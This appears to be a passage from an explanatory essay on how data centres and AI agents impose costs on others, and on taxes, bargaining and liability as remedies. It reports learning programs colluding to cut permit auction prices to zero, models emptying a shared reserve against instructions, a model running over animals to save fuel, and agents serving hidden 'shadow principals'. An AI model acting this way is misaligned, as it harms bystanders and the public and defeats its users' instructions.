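The price effect has been large in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 mostly eastern US states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand is high. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the following year. The $14.7 billion auction and the two after it cost $47.2 billion in total, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of that to existing and expected data centres.

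Much of that money is a pecuniary effect, because power stations that were already running get paid more for the same service. High prices should also attract new power stations, although long waits to connect to the grid have slowed their arrival. None of this helps a family that can't pay its bill, but paying a higher price for electricity is different from paying part of the data centre's own costs.

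Grid costs can support that second complaint. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and substations for a new data centre and charges all its customers in proportion to the power they use. If the data centre uses a fifth of the power, it pays $20 million and the other customers pay $80 million for equipment they didn't need. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that utility customers in seven PJM states would pay $4.3 billion for projects approved in 2024 to connect data centres to the grid. Some of that equipment may also benefit other customers, which would reduce the external cost.

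Data centres can also lower other people's bills when the grid has spare capacity, because a large new customer shares the fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. That period ended before the expensive PJM auctions took effect. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs at the time, but warned that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, adjusted for inflation.

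The effect therefore depends heavily on local rates and on how much capacity is left, so a single national figure would not be very informative. It also depends on contracts. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they asked for, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Without that rule, other customers might have had to pay for lines to data centres that nobody built.

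In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to provide or buy new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades those centres need. In February, Anthropic had promised to pay for its grid upgrades and to cover price increases caused by its demand, which goes beyond paying for external costs. The White House pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it, so a company that keeps it may face higher costs than one that doesn't.

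Some members of Congress want binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require large data centres to get their power from sources separate from the public grid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, including protection from higher electricity bills.

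A data centre that generates its own power can still shift costs onto its neighbours. In Memphis, xAI ran its Colossus data centre partly on gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there in 2025, before the county had permitted any. The county later approved 15. The people who breathe the exhaust bear a one-way external cost, as the people of Lewiston did.

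## Would taxes, bargaining and liability work on AI agents?

Taxes, bargaining and liability could restrain AI agents much as they restrain firms, if a person or company with money is responsible for what each agent does. A charge on exhaust or electricity works whether a manager or an AI agent decides how much to emit or use, because the company pays the bill either way and can rewrite the agent's instructions. Harms that nobody measures are harder to deal with, as are agents whose owners nobody can find.

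### Charging agents for the losses they cause

A regulator who sets a Pigouvian tax has to know how much damage an activity does. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) proposes getting that information from the agents. It uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a rule for making joint decisions when only the participants know what each option is worth to them. Everyone reports what they would gain or lose under every option. A central program picks the option with the highest total and charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others.

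Let *vⱼ*(*x*) be what participant *j* gains from option *x*, and let *y* be the option the program picks. Participant *i* pays

max Σ*vⱼ*(*x*) − Σ*vⱼ*(*y*),

where both sums leave out *i*. The first term is the best that the others could do if *i* did not exist, and the second is what they actually get.

Suppose agents A and B each decide whether to run a gas turbine near a resident's home. Running is worth 50 to A and 40 to B. The resident loses 30 if one turbine runs and 120 if both do.

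| Who runs | A | B | Resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 50 | 0 | −30 | 20 |
| B only | 0 | 40 | −30 | 10 |
| Both | 50 | 40 | −120 | −30 |

The program lets A run and keeps B off. Without A, the best option for the other two would be for B to run, with a combined total of 10. With A running, their total is −30, so A pays the difference of 40 and keeps 10. B pays nothing because A would run alone whether or not B were there.

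A cannot lower this charge by lying, because the charge does not depend on A's own report. If A claimed to gain only 35, the program would choose B, and A would lose its profit of 10. If A really gained only 35 and claimed 50, it would get to run, but it would pay 40 and lose 5.

The standard version of the mechanism, the Clarke rule, treats the resident like the agents. Without the resident, both turbines would run and the agents would gain 90, but with the resident there they gain only 50. The rule therefore charges the resident the difference of 40 for keeping B out, on top of the 30 that the resident loses from A's exhaust. Ng and colleagues prove that nobody loses by taking part under this rule, but their proof assumes that no participant puts a negative value on any outcome, which is false of someone who has to breathe exhaust.

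In effect, the Clarke rule gives the agents the right to pollute and makes the resident pay for relief. Ng and colleagues notice the same oddity in an ordinary sale. If a seller values a good at 100 and the only buyer values it at 60, the seller keeps the good but has to pay 60 under the rule. One of their solutions is to take existing ownership as the starting point, so that nobody pays if nothing changes hands. The program then has to subsidise any sale that happens.

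The resident needs a similar correction. Suppose the resident starts with a right to clean air and pays nothing if both turbines stay off. When A runs, the program has to pay the resident 50, the whole gain that the resident's consent makes possible. A still pays only 40, so somebody has to supply the other 10. Giving the resident A's payment instead would balance the budget but reward exaggeration, because a resident who claimed to lose 49 instead of 30 would raise that payment from 40 to 49. The mechanism can find the best option and give participants a reason to report honestly, but somebody has to decide separately who starts with the right.

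The mechanism also counts only the losses that somebody reports. If nobody reported for the resident, both turbines would run, neither agent would pay, and the resident would lose 120. Having an agent report bystanders' losses is therefore as important as the formula.

Ng and colleagues admit that there is no basic way to enforce the mechanism outside purpose-built platforms, where the operator can refuse to carry out an action until the agent pays. They also warn that it cannot restrain one superintelligent agent whose interests outweigh everyone else's. The mechanism is therefore more plausible for a delivery network or an electricity market than for agents acting freely on the internet.

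### Taxes in simulations

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a central "tax planner", a program that observed every agent and learned what taxes and allowances to set for each. In one of their games, an agent can gain 10 by opening a door, but only if two others each give up 1 to pull a lever. Agents that learned from their own rewards alone failed because none of them had a reason to pull a lever. The planner taxed the agent that opened the door and paid the ones that pulled the levers, and the group soon reached the best possible total of 8.

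In their harder game, five agents could pick apples, which grew only if somebody cleared away waste. Two agents became full-time pickers and paid heavy taxes, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, and the other two did some of each. But the planner could see everything, and its goal was to maximise the agents' combined reward, so it would have given no weight to anyone living downstream who was not one of the agents.

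*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) tests a Pigouvian tax in a setting where more of the harm runs one way. Nine simulated households farm along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, and each year they decide how many fields to irrigate. Households upstream take their water first, which leaves less for the farms below and for the fish in the lake at the end of the river. Without a tax, the six households furthest downstream were in debt by the tenth year. Under a tax that rose with the number of fields, all nine were solvent after a hundred years, and the poorest had more money than the richest had without it.

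Each year, a program computed a Nash equilibrium to decide how many fields those households irrigated, so the result shows what a tax does to players who respond to it perfectly. Shi and colleagues also let three language models make the households' decisions, but did not test the tax on them. Without the tax, the poorest household ended in debt every time, even when the researchers told the models to be altruistic.

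There is some evidence that a tax would affect AI agents. In the farming game *HarvestBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over more animals when going around them used more fuel, so its choices depended on cost. But an agent would also need to notice the tax and work out how to avoid it, and models that emptied a shared reserve against their instructions may not manage that.

Good learners may cause a different problem. Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries that needed permits for their greenhouse gas emissions. Each day, five auctions sold a total of 15,000 permits, and the winner of each auction paid the loser's bid. When both refineries bid what the permits would earn them, the auctions raised $11.2 million a day, or about $750 a permit. When learning programs bid instead, each to raise its own refinery's profit, the price settled at about $100. When the programs bid to raise the refineries'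 joint profit, the price fell to zero, although they communicated only through the auctions.

The price can fall to zero in this kind of auction because a winner pays nothing if the other side bids nothing. The refineries' combined profit rose from $8.4 million to $19.5 million, and almost all of the increase was money the auctions no longer collected. The total number of permits did not change, so the programs' collusion reduced public revenue but did not add to pollution. A fixed tax would be harder to cheat this way because bidders do not set its rate. A regulator that uses permits could set a minimum price, as some governments already do for carbon.

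### Could AI agents bargain for bystanders?

High transaction costs help keep the hundred neighbours of a smoky factory from bargaining with it, and AI agents could do much of the organising at almost no cost. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, says of transaction costs that "AI is collapsing them". Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity*. They expect agents to lower the cost of searching, communicating and writing contracts, but also to congest markets and obscure prices, and they think the net effect on welfare can only be settled by future evidence.

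Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes a much bolder case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier imagines a delivery truck whose agent looks up the price of driving down each street. A family with an asthmatic child has set a high price through its own agent, so the truck either pays a "clean air fee" or takes another route. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and tell a factory what it would have to pay to emit more.

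An agent could attend the neighbours' meeting for pennies, which would remove a real obstacle because nobody would have to give up an evening. But each neighbour would still do better by staying away while others paid.

Software may partly solve free-riding. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that can read each other's code before they act, which allows commitments that people can't make. A neighbour's agent could prove that it will pay if all the others do, and never otherwise. If one person refused, human neighbours would be tempted to pay anyway, but agents bound by this commitment could not, so nobody could free-ride on them. However, a single resident who had no agent, or who told it never to pay, could block the deal for everyone.

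Hadfield and Koh also point out that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to settle than they are. Human negotiators come with their own preferences, but the owner of an AI agent can choose how stubborn it is. In the earlier example of the factory and the hotel, a deal to stop the smoke left $50,000 to share. If each owner tells its agent to refuse anything less than 60 percent of that, the agents will never agree, however quickly they can negotiate.

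Private information remains a problem too. Krier suggests that homeowners facing an unwelcome building could form a club in which each secretly enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software would combine these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. An owner can sometimes raise their payment by overstating their minimum, although Krier says this would not work. If three owners would accept $40,000, $60,000 and $90,000, and all three must consent, the common payment has to be at least $90,000. The third owner can raise it by claiming $110,000, and has good reason to if the developer seems likely to agree.

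Krier would discourage such bluffing by taxing people on the price they claim. That might work, but the asthmatic child's parents would also pay more tax than their neighbours for honestly stating a higher price.

Residents would also need to trust their agents. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser, as well as its user. A company that gives agents to residents for free and sells them to factories might not make the residents' agents bargain very hard.

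Making negotiation easier does not decide who has the right to begin with, either. Krier accepts this and calls the initial assignment of rights a constitutional choice that democratic politics should make. Krier also accepts that a court has to step in if the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay.

### Paying to crawl

AI companies' crawlers are a good early test of automated bargaining. One crawler cost Read the Docs more than $5,000, or about $7 for every million 100-kilobyte pages. Nobody would hire a lawyer to negotiate charges that small, but software could collect them.

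In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began testing "pay per crawl". A site's owner sets a price for each request, and Cloudflare handles the payments. A crawler that has not agreed to pay receives the price instead of the page. Around the same time, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owners chose to let them in.

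A site that blocks a crawler protects only itself and doesn't need other sites to share the cost, so free-riding isn't a problem here. Blocking also gives the owner something close to a right to refuse, regardless of the law. But it works only if Cloudflare can recognise the crawler, and many crawlers are disguised as ordinary browsers. A company that can get the pages free this way has little reason to pay for them.

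Site owners may also want payment for the value of what they publish, which can far exceed the cost of sending it. Bargaining over that payment depends on copyright law. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) argues that bargaining over data has never been tried, because nobody has defined the rights. It quotes Coase's remark that people can't trade rights until they know whether the business doing the damage is liable for it.

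Bargaining over data has begun, though mostly between large companies. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper owner News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Small publications can benefit when a large owner negotiates for them, as when Gannett licensed articles from more than 200 local newspapers to the search company Perplexity. Individual writers and artists have mostly been left out, and Jurcys and Fenwick propose giving them AI agents to negotiate access, credit and payment. They also want human institutions to supervise these agents, because they expect the agents to fail to coordinate, clash and sometimes collude.

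Whether AI companies start with the right to train on copyrighted works depends on the jurisdiction. American courts have not settled whether such training is fair use, which would mean that companies don't need permission. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a tally of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026. That month the White House took the position that training is fair use but left the decision to the courts, while a Senate bill would make companies liable unless they got consent first. EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their works used for training.

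These rules could produce very different bargains. If a company needs consent, it has to find and pay every owner whose work it wants. If owners have to opt out, the many who never hear about the rule will get nothing. Some companies make deals even while the law is unsettled, partly to avoid being sued, but these deals give the most to publishers who can afford to sue.

Even if paid crawling succeeds, it will be hard to copy for most external costs, because it depends on websites being able to block crawlers that haven't paid. A family living near a data centre can't block its air pollution until the operator pays them.

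### Tracing an agent's actions

To sue over harm caused by an AI agent, a victim first has to find out whose agent it was. Hadfield and Koh observed in September 2025 that no identity or registration system for agents existed. People have birth records and identity numbers, and companies have to register before they can use the courts, but an agent can start up, do damage and shut down without ever being registered.

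Suppose a shop tells its agent to reduce delivery costs. The agent hires another company's routing agent, which sends a hundred trucks a day down a quiet street. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a record that traces an action from the original data through the agent's decision to the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The street's residents could use this record to identify both the shop and the routing company, as long as someone required the companies to keep it and prevented the agents from altering it.

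Good records would help with some of liability's old problems more than others. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made her mother's pills, and a complete record would have identified it. But at the lake with ten polluters, everybody already knew who was discharging waste, and the difficulty was that removing any single firm's waste would not have prevented the harm. If AI agents ran the ten firms, a perfect log of their decisions would leave the court with the same problem.

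### Who should pay?

Companies cannot easily avoid liability for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The passenger was a customer and the chatbot only answered questions, so the case was simpler than one in which an agent's actions harm a stranger.

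Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for everything it does. They point out that this goes further than most law. Courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and employers are usually liable only for what their staff do within their authority. Those limits are hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction was to make a million dollars.

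The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For AI agents, this will sometimes be the user and sometimes the developer. In *HarvestBench*, one line of instructions saved almost all the animals with some models, so the person writing the instructions could easily have prevented the harm. If a model ignores clear instructions, only its developer can fix it. Developers would have little reason to improve their models if users were always liable, and users could give careless instructions if developers always were.

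Hadfield and Koh also consider making AI agents legal persons, like corporations, so that victims could sue them directly. An agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Unless those assets had to be substantial, an owner could avoid liability by giving each risky task to a separate agent with $1,000 in its account, just as some companies put dangerous operations in a subsidiary with few assets.

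Compulsory insurance would help, because victims could collect from the insurer and owners would pay for the risk in advance, much as under a Pigouvian tax. If an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage, a policy should cost a little over $1,000 a year. If insurers can tell which agents are safer, they can charge less to cover them, which gives owners a reason to choose those agents.

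### How AI agents differ from firms

Developers can design an agent's goals, but a regulator can't change how much a mill owner cares about the town. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to set minimum standards for training and testing agents, and perhaps license those that work in law or finance. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, this would be like setting every owner's concern for bystanders by law. If all suppliers had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers to a more ruthless rival.

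Without such a rule, competition could push developers the other way. Suppose a developer sells an agent that spends a little of its user's money to avoid harming bystanders. Users who care only about their own costs will prefer a rival's agent that doesn't, just as drivers with smoky cars prefer lenient inspectors. Any standard is also hard to verify, because inspectors can't measure an agent's concern for others as reliably as a chimney's smoke. Hadfield and Koh compare setting an agent's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and note that nobody can be sure what goals the training produced.

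Many agents may be copies of a single model, which could make liability simpler. If all ten firms at the lake used the same model, the developer's design may have killed the fish even though no single firm's choice did. The ordinary "but for" test might then work again, because a court could ask whether the fish would have lived if the developer had built the model differently. A developer that paid for all the harm done by copies of its model would also have reason to consider their combined effect, as would a company that owned both the banana plantations and the fishing boats. This would not help if the ten firms used models from ten developers.

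Copies also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which makes them harder to insure. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1 percent chance of doing $100,000 of damage in a year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten accidents a year, costing $1 million in total, and set premiums to match. If they are copies that all fail together, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but in one year out of a hundred it will owe $100 million. The average cost is the same, but a small insurer would go bankrupt in that year and be unable to pay the victims in full.

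Agents also act quickly. Hadfield and Koh cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. By contrast, Saúl Luciano Lliuya's suit against one power company took almost ten years. Liability can still deter the owner of a fast agent, who has time to think before switching it on, but it can't stop the damage once it begins. Automatic limits are better suited to stopping it. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too far, and a platform could pause agents that exceeded a set amount of traffic or spending.

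Speed can also help regulators. A charge for using a crowded road or power line could change every few minutes, and agents could respond each time, which few human customers would bother to do. But agents that adapt quickly to a price can quickly find its weaknesses too, as the refineries' bidding programs did.

Finally, an agent may have no money and no reason to want any, which seriously weakens the VCG mechanism. In the worked case, A reported its gain honestly because a false report could cost it money. If nobody could collect the payment, A and B could each claim to gain 1,000, and both turbines would run. A firm that fails to pay loses its property and eventually its business. If an agent has no assets, either an owner who would feel the loss has to pay, or the platform has to require a deposit before the agent can act.

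### Keeping the institutions answerable to people

All these remedies need institutions that act on people's behalf to set the tax, decide who starts with the right to clean air, and enforce contracts and judgments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's control over such institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, governments and companies will have less need to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of control can spread from one area to another, for example when companies use wealth gained from AI to influence the law.

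A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages may come to depend on taxes from AI companies if AI replaces many workers. Raising the charge on data centre exhaust would then risk driving away the companies that fund the government, while the people breathing the exhaust would pay very little tax. The formula for the best tax would be the same, but the government would have less reason to apply it.

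Krier is more hopeful because AI could audit public spending, watch for signs that an industry has captured its regulator, and help settle disputes. These uses would make it harder for officials to serve a few companies at the public's expense. This is a fair reply to the worry that officials will be able to hide what they do, but it is less convincing when they don't need to hide it. As Krier acknowledges, no outside authority can force a government to keep its promises, and an audit changes little if nobody has the power to act on it.

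People also have sources of influence other than their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Voters could keep that influence even if AI did most of the work, as long as elections still decided who governed. People in other countries and people not yet born can't vote in those elections, and they already get the least protection from taxes, bargaining and lawsuits.
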